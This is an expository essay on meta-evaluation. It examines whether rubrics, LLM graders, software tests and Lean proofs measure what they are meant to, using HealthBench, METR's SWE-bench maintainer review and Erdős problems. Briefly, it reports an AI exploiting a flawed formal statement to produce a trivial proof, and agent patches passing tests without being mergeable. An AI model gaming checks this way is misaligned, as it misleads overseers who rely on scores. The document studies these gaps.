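# Meta-evaluation: checking whether stated criteria capture what matters

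## Criteria, graders and two meanings of meta-evaluation

Meta-evaluation is the evaluation of an evaluation. The idea comes from educational research, and it matters for artificial intelligence because language models now grade much of what other language models produce. They usually do this by checking the work against each item in a written list of requirements. A model can misjudge whether the work meets a requirement, but the list itself can also be wrong, and more careful grading does not correct a mistake in the list.

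### One answer, four criteria

A clinician writes to a medical chatbot about a patient with haemophilia, a disorder in which blood clots poorly. The patient has a large joint bleed. The team has given replacement clotting factor, but the blood pressure keeps falling, the swelling is getting worse, and the clinician is not sure what to do. The chatbot replies that the team should give fluids to support the blood pressure and continue the clotting factor, adjusting the dose as they monitor factor levels. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, print this exchange with four requirements and a verdict on each. (They work for Synduct, the chatbot's maker.)

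| Criterion | Weight | Verdict | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user within the first one or two sentences to call for help, such as a rapid response team | +10 | Not met | 0 |
| Fails to direct the user to call emergency help | −10 | Met | −10 |
| Mentions fluid resuscitation | +7 | Met | +7 |
| Recommends factor replacement and gives a specific dose | +8 | Not met | 0 |

Each row states a criterion, a requirement that a piece of work either meets or does not meet. The −10 criterion describes a fault, so a response that "meets" it loses points. The whole list is a rubric, a term that *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces to educational measurement. The grader decides whether each criterion is met. Here the grader is a physician or a language model; in other fields it may be a test suite or a proof checker. *Autorubric* (Rao and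 Callison-Burch, 2026) recommends sending a language-model grader each criterion in a separate request, so that a good impression on one point does not affect the verdict on another.

The number beside each criterion is its weight, though not every rubric has weights. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese medical benchmark in which each case has thirty equally weighted criteria. The designers concede that this ignores that some errors do more harm than others.

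The usual score divides the points that a response earned by the most it could have earned:

score = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) ÷ (sum of the positive weights)

The chatbot met two criteria, weighted −10 and +7, for a total of −3. The positive weights add up to 10 + 7 + 8 = 25, so the score is −3/25, or −0.12. If the chatbot had opened by telling the clinician to call the rapid response team, it would have gained 10 points and avoided the 10-point deduction, for a score of 17/25, or 0.68. That one sentence changes the score by 0.80 because two criteria in the rubric cover the same instruction.

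Evaluators differ over what to do with a score below zero. Ravichandran and colleagues raise it to zero immediately. According to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), the official rule for HealthBench, the benchmark behind this example, is to leave negative scores unchanged, average over all conversations, and then clip the average to the range from 0 to 1. If this response is averaged with another that scored 0.50, the official rule gives 0.19, while raising the negative score first gives 0.25. Rubrics made up only of penalties need a separate rule because the formula would divide by zero. Rao and Callison-Burch start those at 1 and subtract in proportion to the penalties incurred.

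### Reliability and validity

Grading is reliable when repeated or different gradings of the same work agree, as they would if two physicians and a language model all returned the four verdicts in the table, and returned them again next week. Validity is the degree to which a score supports a particular conclusion. A score of −0.12 is good evidence that the response lacked something the rubric's writers thought essential, but much weaker evidence that the chatbot is dangerous, or that a rival scoring 0.30 would have served this patient better. Thomas, Craswell and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evaluation Validity in Information Retrieval* that a measure must be reliable to be valid, but that reliability alone does not make it valid.

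Content validity concerns the list of criteria itself. A rubric has it to the degree that its criteria cover what matters, in proportion, and nothing else. The clotting factor criterion, as printed, requires a specific dose but not a correct one, so any grader who kept to the wording would give the 8 points to a wrong dose stated precisely. The proportions are also open to doubt, because mentioning fluids counts for almost as much as dosing the clotting factor. That may be right, but it is a medical judgement made by whoever set the weights, not by the grader.

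### What people do with the scores

One use is to compare systems. *InclusionMed* (2026) ran 22 models through five medical benchmarks and averaged the results, which ranged from 17.5 to 49.1 out of 100. Google's Gemini 4 Argon came first, 0.2 points ahead of Anthropic's Opus 5.5. A one-point change on one of the five benchmarks would close that gap, so small decisions about criteria can change a ranking.

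Developers also train models on rubric scores. In reinforcement learning, a model writes responses to a prompt, a grader scores them, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. A computer can directly check a sum or a sorting program but not advice about a bleeding patient, so developers use a rubric score instead. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, cite two projects, OpenRubrics and RubricHub, that improved models' results on HealthBench with this kind of training. They also point out that a clinical error the rubric misses does not lower the model's score in testing or training.

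### HealthBench and HealthBench Professional

OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025, and much of the research on rubrics now uses it. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that it contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 distinct criteria, and was built with 262 physicians who have practised in 60 countries. The conversations imitate real exchanges between a model and a patient or clinician. OpenAI produced them partly by synthetic generation and partly by having people probe models for weaknesses, and selected them for difficulty.

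Each conversation has its own rubric, with criteria weighted between −10 and +10. Most criteria belong to a single conversation, but 34 "consensus" criteria recur across many conversations. Ravichandran and colleagues describe sorting the results by conversation, using seven themes (such as emergency referrals and responding under uncertainty), and by criterion, using five axes (accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality and instruction following). The standard grader is GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model.

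HealthBench Professional followed in 2026 and covers clinicians' own use of chatbots. Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026), in *MDIA*, report that OpenAI started with 15,079 conversations by clinicians and kept 525, drawn from 50 countries and 26 specialties. The conversations include consultations about care, documentation and medical research, and some are attempts to make a model fail. The scoring formula is the same, except that it deducts about 0.03 for every thousand characters beyond the first two thousand.

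HealthBench Professional's rubrics are much shorter than HealthBench's. In *Position*, Kaul and Khurshid (2026) count 1,135 criteria for its 525 conversations, or 2.16 per conversation, against 11.45 in the HealthBench sample that Farrow and colleagues used. Each criterion therefore accounts for far more of the score, and a quality without its own criterion is less likely to be covered by another. In *InclusionMed*, the collaboration kept HealthBench Professional and dropped the original HealthBench, which had not distinguished well enough between eight models in a trial.

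OpenAI also scored answers written by physicians on HealthBench Professional. They averaged 0.437, while OpenAI's own ChatGPT for Clinicians reached 0.590. Physicians also scored low when Zheng and colleagues had them answer 285 of their Chinese cases, meeting about 10 of the 30 criteria on average. We can't tell from the scores alone whether physicians leave out things they ought to say or the criteria list things a good answer doesn't need.

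### Checking the grader and checking the criteria

The philosopher Michael Scriven introduced the word "meta-evaluation" in 1969, while writing about educational products, to mean the evaluation of evaluations in general. Within a few years he was urging evaluators to look past a programme's stated goals and compare its actual effects with the needs of the people it was for.

In research on language models, the meaning of "meta-evaluation" has narrowed, and it now usually means checking a grader against human labels. HealthBench includes data for this, which *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) describes in detail. Of the 262 physicians, 186 judged pairs of a model response and one of the 34 consensus criteria, recording whether the response met the criterion. They gave 60,896 verdicts on 29,511 pairs, typically two per pair. A candidate grader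 judges the same pairs, and the macro-F1 score measures how well its verdicts match the physicians'.

F1 is calculated separately for each verdict, "met" and "not met". It combines how often the grader is right when it gives that verdict with the share of the physicians' verdicts of that kind that it finds. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two scores, which keeps a grader from scoring well by always giving the more common verdict. About 77% of the physicians' verdicts are "met", so a grader that always answered "met" would agree with them 77% of the time but have a macro-F1 of only about 0.44. GPT-4.1 reaches 0.709, which is roughly how well physicians agree with one another.

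Other researchers can reuse these data to test a grader before relying on it. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of the AI summaries that Google shows with its search results, graded 3,474 summaries against HealthBench criteria and computed macro-F1 on 3,000 rows of the physician data. It also included an analysis without the criteria about seeking or referring to care. Macro-F1 doesn't measure whether those criteria should count toward the score.

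The physicians who supplied the labels answered a yes-or-no question about a given criterion. They were not asked whether the criterion should have been included. Kaul and Khurshid note that a consensus had already established that each of these criteria was relevant to its conversation, but this covers only 34 of HealthBench's 48,562 criteria. Relevance is also a weaker property than content validity, because every criterion on a list can be relevant while the list omits what matters most.

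Checking the criteria is a different task from checking the grader. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, reviewers flagged 67 items, and about a third of the problems came from the original criteria. In one conversation, a 50-year-old with no family history of cancer asks which screenings to have. Two criteria, worth 7 points each, reward the response for listing screenings for other conditions and giving general lifestyle advice. Four others in the same rubric penalise it for straying from the question. Even if a grader applied all six correctly, the response would gain and lose points for the same sentences.

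An older and more serious example comes from web search. Hyperlinks are extremely useful for finding better pages, but in the early years of the Web Track at TREC, a long-running series of shared tests for search systems, several teams tried using them and concluded that they did not help, or did harm. Thomas and colleagues attribute this error to tasks and relevance criteria that did not represent how people use the web. Applying those criteria more carefully would only have made the wrong conclusion look more certain.

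Two terms distinguish these failures. Grader error is the difference between the score given and the score that faultless application of the criteria would give. If a grader had overlooked the advice about fluids in the haemophilia case, the score would have been −10/25, or −0.40, instead of −0.12, a grader error of 0.28. The criteria gap is the difference between the score under faultless application and how well the work serves its purpose, meaning the interest of the client, patient or user that the criteria stand for. This gap can't be calculated from the table, which doesn't record what happened to the patient.

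Thomas and colleagues use "meta-evaluation" to cover both meanings. They compare an evaluation with "gold" judgements, which come from people who know the topic and had the need themselves. A poor match could come from a careless grader or from the wrong criteria, and these problems need quite different remedies. From here on, "meta-evaluation" on its own means checking the criteria.

Farrow and colleagues illustrate why that check needs its own name. They have the same grader use the same rubric to score two versions of a medical answer, one with a safe instruction and the other with a dangerous hundredfold error in the dose. The two scores are indistinguishable. If no criterion concerns the dose, the grader may have applied the rubric correctly, so the criteria need to be checked separately from the grader.

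## What a reliable grader establishes

Recent tests suggest that the best language models apply clear criteria about as well as trained people do. If they applied criteria badly, it would make sense to improve the graders before working on the criteria. The tests also show that a grader can be extremely consistent and still be wrong.

### How well language models apply criteria

The largest of these tests used no rubric. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) gave 21 models pairs of answers from three benchmarks, asked which answer was better, and collected about 541,000 judgements. They repeated each comparison three to five times for 16 of the models. Test-retest reliability, which measures how consistently a grader agrees with itself, averaged 0.943 on the benchmark MT-Bench, where 1 is perfect.

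A grader that always chose the first answer would have perfect test-retest reliability. The most repeatable model, Alibaba's small Qwen 3 8B, had a reliability of 0.992 but was also the most sensitive to the order of the answers. When a grader sees every pair in both orders, the answer shown first should win half the time. Qwen 3 8B's position bias, the distance from that half, was 0.192, so the first answer won either about 69% or about 31% of comparisons. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and a position bias of 0.125, while the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost no bias (0.002).

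Norman and colleagues ran the models at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from their output, so high repeatability is not very surprising. They also turned off step-by-step reasoning in the models that have it, which may make those models look like worse judges than they are.

Agreement with people needs care too, because two graders will sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

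κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

On MT-Bench, a model that agreed with people on about 85% of comparisons had a κ of only about 0.48. Chance agreement can't explain most of this gap, although Norman and colleagues attribute it to chance. With three possible verdicts (first, second or tie) and chance agreement of about a third, 85% agreement would give a κ of about 0.78. More likely, their raw figure leaves out the comparisons that people called ties. Results also depend on the benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 models on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, where the labels reflect objective correctness.

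Other studies tested rubric grading itself. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 2,458 verdicts, each on a single criterion. Of these, 1,615 concerned research reports and 843 concerned coding runs, which are long logs of an AI agent's work on a program. Two groups of people independently labelled every item. They agreed on 90.4% of the items (κ = 0.808), and rechecking the evidence settled the rest.

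Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the highest balanced accuracy on research reports, at 94.7%, and GPT-5.4 had the highest on coding runs, at 89.4%. Balanced accuracy averages the share of met criteria and the share of unmet criteria that the grader identifies correctly, so guessing gives 50%. The human figure of 90.4% is plain agreement and not strictly comparable, but the best models are clearly in the same range as careful people.

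A simplified example from the same work illustrates the remaining errors. A user asks a coding assistant to paste a secret key, and the assistant refuses, explaining that its workspace has a strict rule against exposing secrets. The criterion is that the assistant should not quote or paraphrase its hidden instructions. The grader marks the criterion as met because the assistant protected the key, even though its explanation revealed one of those instructions.

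A majority vote over three to five gradings by the same model removed some random mistakes. Further votes added little, because they can't correct a mistake that the model makes every time. Three of the strongest models made largely different mistakes, with an average overlap of 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding runs. That suggests a different model is a better check than another vote from the same one.

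These results apply to unusually clean criteria. Peng and colleagues inspected a sample of criteria from published benchmarks and found many that were ambiguous or impossible to verify. Before testing any grader, they removed criteria that called for subjective preferences, depended on missing information or bundled several conditions together. This is a sensible way to test graders, but it means someone had already checked the criteria for some of the faults that make grading hard.

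In *RUBRICEVAL*, Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) looked for hard cases instead. Four models graded whole rubrics, and the researchers kept only the criteria on which the models disagreed. The same models then graded those criteria one at a time, and the 2,034 on which they now agreed became the easy set. Two other models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, judged the rest, and the 1,452 on which those two agreed became the hard set.

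On the hard set, GPT-4o scored 56.0%, barely better than guessing. GPT-4.1, the standard HealthBench grader, scored 63.1%, Gemini 3 Pro scored 83.0%, and o3 scored 84.8%. These scores don't measure everyday accuracy, because the items were chosen for disagreement among models, o3 helped set the labels, and people agreed with the labels on only 85% of a sample of 160.

Grader error can still change a published score substantially. Pan and colleagues had three models grade the same set of responses against another benchmark's criteria. When each model graded all the criteria at once without giving reasons, the scores ranged from 55% to 80%. When the models graded each criterion separately and explained their verdicts, the range narrowed to between 62% and 74%. This supports Rao and Callison-Burch's advice to give the grader one criterion at a time.

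Older graders sometimes gave overall verdicts that had little to do with the criteria. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) asked four models to compare answers on five criteria and then give an overall verdict. The criterion scores left unexplained 26% of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's overall verdicts and about 90% of the variation in those of DeepSeek-R1-32B with its reasoning switched off. A rubric score avoids this problem because a formula computes it from the verdicts on individual criteria.

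### When the experts disagree

Peng's annotators could settle their differences by going back to the evidence, but physicians often can't. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the physicians who supplied HealthBench's grading data disagreed on 22.5% of cases, where each case pairs one response with one criterion.

This is a lot of disagreement for a yes-or-no question. About 77% of the verdicts are "met", so two physicians answering at random at that rate would disagree in about 35% of cases (2 × 0.77 × 0.23). The actual disagreement rate is 22.5%, which gives a chance-corrected agreement (κ) of roughly 1 − 0.225/0.354, or 0.36. Peng's annotators, who had cleaner criteria and more factual questions, reached 0.808.

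Differences in strictness between physicians are not the main reason they disagree. The identity of the physician accounts for 2.4% of the variance in verdicts and the criterion for 15.8%. The other 81.8% depends on the particular case. That last figure includes ordinary differences between responses, some of which plainly meet a criterion while others plainly don't, so it doesn't measure disagreement. When Borgohain and Mariathas analysed disagreement directly, the criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of it. Some of the rest may be inconsistency within individual physicians, but none of them graded the same case twice, so the data can't show how much.

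Missing information makes disagreement more likely. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13.2% where there was no uncertainty and 13.4% where the only uncertainty was medical. One plausible reason is that physicians can agree that a response should admit the evidence is unsettled, but can't easily agree whether advice suits a patient whose age and medication are unknown. Even so, these categories of uncertainty explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

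Disagreement among experts limits how closely a grader can agree with them. Suppose that two physicians grade every case and agree on 77.5% of them. A grader that matched them on all of those cases could match only one of them on each remaining case, so its average agreement with a physician could not exceed 77.5% plus half of 22.5%, or 88.75%.

A grader that agrees with each physician 77.5% of the time, as often as they agree with each other, falls 11.25 points short of the maximum. In about 11% of all cases, then, the two physicians must agree and the grader must contradict them both. A third physician with the same level of agreement would do so just as often. Matching the physicians' level of agreement is therefore a fair test of whether a model can stand in for another physician, but it doesn't show that the model's verdicts are right.

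Borgohain and Mariathas suggest reporting results separately for cases where physicians agree and cases where they disagree. This would help distinguish a poor grader from one that merely sided with one physician over another.

### Separating grader error from the criteria gap

The total error in a score is the criteria gap plus the grader error. If V is how well the work serves its purpose, S the score under faultless grading and G the score given, then:

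V − G = (V − S) + (S − G)

The equation is only arithmetic (S cancels out), but it shows what a better grader can and can't change.

Suppose a medical answer deserves 40 out of 100 for its usefulness to the patient. The rubric is far too generous, so applying it perfectly would give the answer 85. The actual grader overlooks something and gives it 80.

| Grader | Score given (G) | Criteria gap (V − S) | Grader error (S − G) | Total error (V − G) |
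|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly too harsh | 80 | −45 | +5 | −40 |
| Perfect | 85 | −45 | 0 | −45 |
| Slightly too generous | 90 | −45 | −5 | −50 |

Replacing the harsh grader with a perfect one increases the size of the total error from 40 to 45, because the harsh grader's error had cancelled part of the rubric's. Replacing the generous grader with a perfect one reduces it from 50 to 45. In both cases, the remaining error of 45 comes entirely from the criteria gap.

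Over many pieces of work, random grading mistakes make scores less accurate on average, even when they occur in both directions. Reducing these mistakes helps much more when the criteria are nearly right than when they are badly wrong. If the criteria gap is always −45 and the grader's errors average zero with a standard deviation of 5, the mean squared error is 45² + 5², or 2,050. A perfect grader lowers it to 2,025, an improvement of about 1%. If the gap were only 3 points, the same change would lower the mean squared error from 34 to 9.

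The subtraction assumes that V, S and G are on a common scale. S and G are both rubric scores, but usefulness to a patient isn't measured in rubric points. Someone has to put it on that scale, perhaps by asking experts to rate whole answers from 0 to 100. If those experts are harsh, the criteria gap will look larger than it is. Comparing two systems removes any harshness that lowers both ratings equally, but it doesn't help if ten points on the experts' scale represent a bigger difference than ten points on the rubric's.

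The equation also needs a single value for S. If a criterion is so vague that competent physicians can't agree on what it requires, they can apply it faultlessly and still give different scores. Their disagreement then looks like grader error, but the way to reduce it is to rewrite the criterion.

### Software tests that pass and patches that fail

Much of the difficulty with scales doesn't arise in software, because both the grader and the person it stands in for can answer yes or no. A test suite also applies its criteria almost exactly, because it runs the program and checks the results. That leaves little grader error to confuse with the criteria gap.

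SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. An AI agent writes a patch (a change to the code), which counts as a success if it passes automated tests. In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, published a comparison of those tests with the judgement of maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts.

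METR recruited four maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 patches by five AI models. Of these, 265 had passed the tests. The other 31 had failed, and METR included them to see whether the tests were rejecting good work. The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches written by people that the projects had already accepted. METR did not tell the maintainers where any patch came from.

The maintainers approved only 68% of the human patches, so the comparison includes some inconsistency. METR corrected for this by dividing each approval rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% approval gets an adjusted rate of 50%. After this correction, approval averaged 24.2 percentage points below the test pass rate, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged into the project. Without the correction, the difference is 34.9 points.

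Almost all the errors were patches that passed the tests but that a maintainer would have rejected. The failed patches covered 27 problems, and the tests had rejected a patch that a maintainer would have accepted on only one of them. Some of the patches that passed did not fix the reported problem, and others broke something else in the program. Many worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, which matters to a maintainer who has to look after the code for years but may not matter to a user who only wants the bug gone.

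METR's correction is reasonable but rough. It assumes that maintainers reject good AI patches as often as good human ones. It also doesn't account for bad patches that maintainers approve by mistake. Any such patches would make the true gap wider.

The size of the gap also depends on when and how the study was done. The newest model in it dates from 2025. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human contributor could revise a patch after a maintainer's comments. METR expects that better prompting would fix many of the faults.

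### Proof checkers and the wrong theorem

A proof checker is an even stricter grader. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a person or an AI writes a statement and its proof in a formal language, and a program verifies that every step follows. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this suits language models well, because if a model invents a nonsensical proof, the checker will reject it and the model will have to try again. The checker is a small, verified program, so getting an invalid proof past it is virtually impossible. Kleppmann would prefer AI-written code with a proof of correctness to code written by hand.

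A proof about a program is only as useful as the property it establishes. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input, and a program that met both requirements could still be too slow to use. Similarly, a proof that a program never crashes does not show that its answers are correct.

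Something similar happened in November 2025, when Aristotle, an AI system made by Harmonic, proved problem 124 of the many left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. It wrote the proof in Lean without human help. Nguyễn (2025), in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, asked other Lean users whether this was a big deal. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that, before everyone got excited, someone who knew the problem should confirm that the formal statement was the right one.

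Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, explained in the same discussion that the proof was correct and that Erdős really had asked the question. But Erdős had asked two versions of it, and Aristotle had solved the easier one. The harder version comes from a 1996 paper that Erdős wrote with three colleagues, and the new proof appears not to apply to it.

The error seems to have been in Erdős's statement of the problem, not in its translation into Lean. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Harmonic's Boris Alexeev, who believed the formal statement was faithful to the problem as the website gave it, and the mathematician Terence Tao, who traced the trouble to a key hypothesis that Erdős had left out. Without that hypothesis, the problem follows from a known result called Brown's criterion. Bloom wondered whether Erdős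 had miswritten the problem when he repeated it in two collections in 1997, but called this speculation and noted that the 1996 paper doesn't mention the easy solution either.

The error in problem 480 arose at a later stage than the one in problem 124. According to the mathematician John Baez, Aristotle exploited a mistake in the formal statement to find a trivial proof. The checker worked correctly on both problems. Comparing the Lean version of problem 480 with the written problem would have exposed the mistake, but for problem 124 someone had to know what else Erdős had written.

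In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) show how common the difficulty was when AI worked through these problems in bulk. In December 2025 they ran a Google DeepMind system on 700 problems that Bloom's website listed as open. The system wrote its proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, and people graded them. Of the 200 solutions that the reviewers could definitely mark right or wrong, 63 were technically correct, but only 13 of those answered the question Erdős had meant to ask.

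The other 50 relied on a reading of the problem that missed its point and often made it trivial. Usually the system had used the wrong meaning of a technical term because nobody had given it the website's conventions. Some problems were missing a condition because of a transcription error. Problem 75 was harder to diagnose because the website had copied it accurately from a paper by Erdős and the system had solved it correctly. Outside experts pointed out that Erdős's own wording was flawed.

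Feng and colleagues point out that formal verification would not have helped with any of this. It might have settled a different dispute, over the system's original solution to problem 1051. Four of the five mathematicians who graded the solution accepted it. The fifth objected that one step appealed to "standard" theorems without enough detail, and discussion did not resolve the disagreement. A proof checker would have required the missing detail, which removes a source of grader error but does not test whether the right statement was chosen.

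AI has since solved much harder problems of this kind. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), the result shook the mathematical world. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) collects 68 problems that were open in August 2026, selected for interest and difficulty, and 17 of them now have solutions.

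To count as solving one of them, a model must prove the conjecture or its negation in Lean. Epoch AI chose this format partly because a program that checks a concrete answer, such as a graph, can accept wrong answers and reject right ones. Lean avoids these errors once the statement is fixed, but the designers still had to choose which problems were worth solving and make sure that each formal statement matched the intended question.

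## Criteria and the purposes they stand for

The criterion for an Erdős problem should match the question Erdős meant to ask, which his papers often settle. It is harder to say what the criteria should match when people ask for help with their own lives, because what they say, what they mean and what would do them good can all differ.

### What "what matters" can mean

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six things that designers could have an AI system follow. Suppose a woman gives an assistant her job application and writes, "Correct the spelling." What the assistant does can depend on which of the six it follows.

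| The assistant follows | Meaning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What she tells it to do | It corrects the spelling and leaves the wrong company's name in the first line |
| Expressed intentions | What she means by telling it | It also corrects the company's name |
| Revealed preferences | What her behaviour suggests she prefers | It adds flattering adjectives, because she has accepted every such edit before |
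| Informed preferences | What she would want if she were rational and informed | It cuts the application to two pages, because this employer discards longer ones |
| Interests | What is best for her, objectively speaking | It urges her to look for a day job, because night shifts bring on her seizures |
| Values | What it morally ought to do | It refuses to polish her claim to a diploma that she does not have |

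A rubric's purpose corresponds to her interests, which the assistant could not reliably learn by asking her. She knows about the seizures and wants the job anyway. If the assistant asked what she needed, she would say "just the spelling" and mean it. Giving her more information would not help either, since, as Gabriel points out, a fully informed person can still want something harmful.

People may also want too little. Gabriel cites the economist Amartya Sen, who observed that people with few opportunities and little hope reconcile themselves to deprivation more easily than others do. After years of rejections, the applicant may try only for posts far below her training and say that they suit her. Similarly, a patient who is used to hurried appointments may give a hurried answer full marks. Behaviour is not a more reliable guide. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) gives the example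 of a person who clicks on a link without benefiting from it.

Her opinion still matters. Gabriel counts autonomy among the things that make a life go well, along with health, security and education, so an assistant that keeps overruling her for her own good also does her some harm. He thinks people mostly agree about what belongs on that list. That may be true, but people who agree on the list can still disagree about how much risk of a seizure a salary is worth, and whoever sets a rubric's weights has to decide questions like that.

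Considering only a person's interests also leaves out harm to others. Stealing might be in someone's interest, and the false diploma might get this woman a job at the expense of an honest applicant. Gabriel favours values for this reason, and because moral principles can combine a person's own directions with limits on what anyone may do. A criterion that penalises the false diploma protects people other than the woman who asked for it.

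### Rules written for the usual case

Even people who agree on the purpose may be unable to write a criterion that always serves it. The classic argument comes from Book 5 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, where Aristotle discusses equity, the correction of law in cases that it handles badly. It has four steps:

1. Every law is a general statement.
2. About some things, no general statement is correct in every case.
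3. A legislator who must make a law about such things therefore writes for the usual case, knowing that the law will sometimes be wrong.
4. When an unusual case comes up, it is right to decide it as the legislator would have done if he had been present.

Aristotle compares this kind of correction to the lead ruler that builders used on Lesbos, which bent to fit the stone. He blames the error on the subject matter, not on the law or the legislator. If he is right, a criterion can give the wrong result even though its writer did nothing wrong.

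The second step covers only some tasks. "The output contains the same items as the input, in order" is a correct requirement for sorting any list. Medical advice is different, even when a criterion is written for a single conversation, as most in HealthBench are. Such a criterion doesn't have to suit every patient, but it does have to suit every possible response, and its writer had not seen them all. In the haemophilia case, a response that gave urgent instructions in its first two sentences and said to call the rapid response team in its third would miss 10 points, though the clinician would read the third sentence seconds later.

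The fourth step is weaker. If several physicians approved a criterion for different reasons, there may be no single answer to what they would have said about an unusual response. It is also unclear who should make the correction. The legal philosopher John Gardner reads Aristotle as letting judges depart from the law. *Aristotle on Equity, Law, and Justice* (Beever, 2004) disputes this reading, partly because Aristotle elsewhere contrasts the arbitrator, who goes by the equity of a case, with the judge, who goes by the law. Aristotle also warned against changing laws lightly and thought it better to leave some small errors alone. So Aristotle's argument gives a good reason to expect criteria to give wrong results in some cases, but not much reason to let graders correct them.

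Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, describes the problem by comparing a rule with its justification, the aim it serves. A rule is over-inclusive when it applies to cases where its justification doesn't, and under-inclusive when it leaves out cases where its justification applies. The first two examples below are his. The third adapts an essay rule from *From Literal to Liberal* (2025), a paper about how language models handle exceptions, and the last comes from the haemophilia rubric.

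| Rule | Likely justification | Covers too much | Covers too little |
|---|---|---|---|
| No dogs in the restaurant | Diners should be able to eat in peace | A well-behaved guide dog | A bear |
| Nobody under sixteen may drive | Only responsible people should drive | A careful fifteen-year-old | A reckless adult |
| Essays may not cite sources over five years old | Students should use good, current scholarship | The most important book on a historical event, now twenty years old | A worthless article from last year |
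| Eight points for recommending clotting factor with a specific dose | The patient should get the right treatment | A wrong dose, stated precisely | Advice to follow the dosing plan that the patient's specialist has already written |

When a prohibition covers too much, it shuts out something harmless. When a criterion that awards points covers too much, bad work earns them.

Schauer points out that a rule picks out features, such as a driver's age, that usually but not always go with what the rule's maker cares about. People truly follow the rule only if they apply it even in cases where the two don't match, which Schauer calls treating the rule as entrenched. If they consult its justification every time, it is only a rule of thumb. Anyone who truly follows such a rule will therefore sometimes get the wrong result.

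This is hard to dispute, but partly because so much of it follows from Schauer's definition of a rule. It doesn't show how often a rule will give the wrong result. A rule about age may be wrong for many drivers, while a well-chosen medical criterion may be wrong for very few responses. Schauer adds that even a rule that has fitted its justification perfectly so far can fail in a case nobody imagined.

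### Criteria that appear during the judging

Aristotle and Schauer consider rules that fit a case badly. D. Royce Sadler, who studies university assessment, focuses on how markers respond when the listed criteria fit an essay badly. Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, reports that markers often judge an essay brilliant overall even though its scores on the separate criteria are not outstanding, or mediocre even though those scores are good. Sometimes the marker can identify the reason, a quality that is crucial for this essay but missing from the list. But students have been promised that only the listed criteria count, so many markers adjust the individual scores until the total gives the grade they think the essay deserves.

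Sadler's first premise is that every list of criteria is a sample of the possible criteria. Published lists for essays usually have between 6 and 12, but when he combined such lists he found more than 50, and he could have found more. Some essays will therefore have important qualities that a given list omits. His second premise is that markers recognise some qualities from experience but cannot put them into words.

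The third premise is that adding up the scores on each criterion gives the overall quality. But two qualities together may be worth more or less than the sum of their separate scores. With six criteria, a sum ignores any such interactions among 15 pairs and 42 larger combinations. High scores on some criteria can also make up for a low score on any other, however important. If a rubric has five equally weighted criteria and one of them is "answers the question", a polished essay on the wrong subject can still score 80%.

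Sadler concludes that many works would get different grades under preset criteria than under rubric-free judgement, even if markers made no mistakes.

Sadler's own observations weaken the first premise. He notes that criteria overlap, and that the first few a marker scores often account for nearly everything significant about the work. If so, a list of ten may work well for most essays even though it leaves out forty other criteria. Unusual essays remain a problem, but a claim about "many works" needs a count, and Sadler relied on conversations with academics.

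He also assumes that each essay has a true grade, which he admits begs the question. He argues for rubric-free judgement on the grounds that it can take in more of the work. But a marker who can take in more doesn't necessarily do so, and fixed formulas have sometimes matched or beaten experts at other tasks.

*A critical review of the arguments against the use of rubrics* (Panadero and Jonsson, 2020) compared critics' claims with the evidence across 27 publications. According to the Chartered College of Teaching's *Revitalising rubrics*, it found little empirical support for any of the five main criticisms, one of which concerns the limits of criteria. Panadero and Jonsson thought the remaining worries largely disappear when teachers use rubrics to help students improve rather than to grade them. This is less reassuring for AI evaluation, which usually aims to produce a score.

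Sadler offers a useful test for any set of criteria, which is to look for outstanding work that doesn't excel on every criterion, and for work that is strong on every criterion but still isn't good. The criteria are adequate to the extent that people who try hard can find neither. METR's maintainers found many examples of the second kind among patches that had passed every test.

### Whether graders should bend a criterion

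Sadler's markers were bending their criteria, and perhaps some essays got fairer grades as a result. This suggests an argument that more consistent grading can make the effects of a bad criterion worse. A criterion sometimes gives an essay the wrong grade. Human graders notice some of these errors and bend the criterion to correct them. Language models do so less often, so more of the errors end up in the scores when a model replaces a person.

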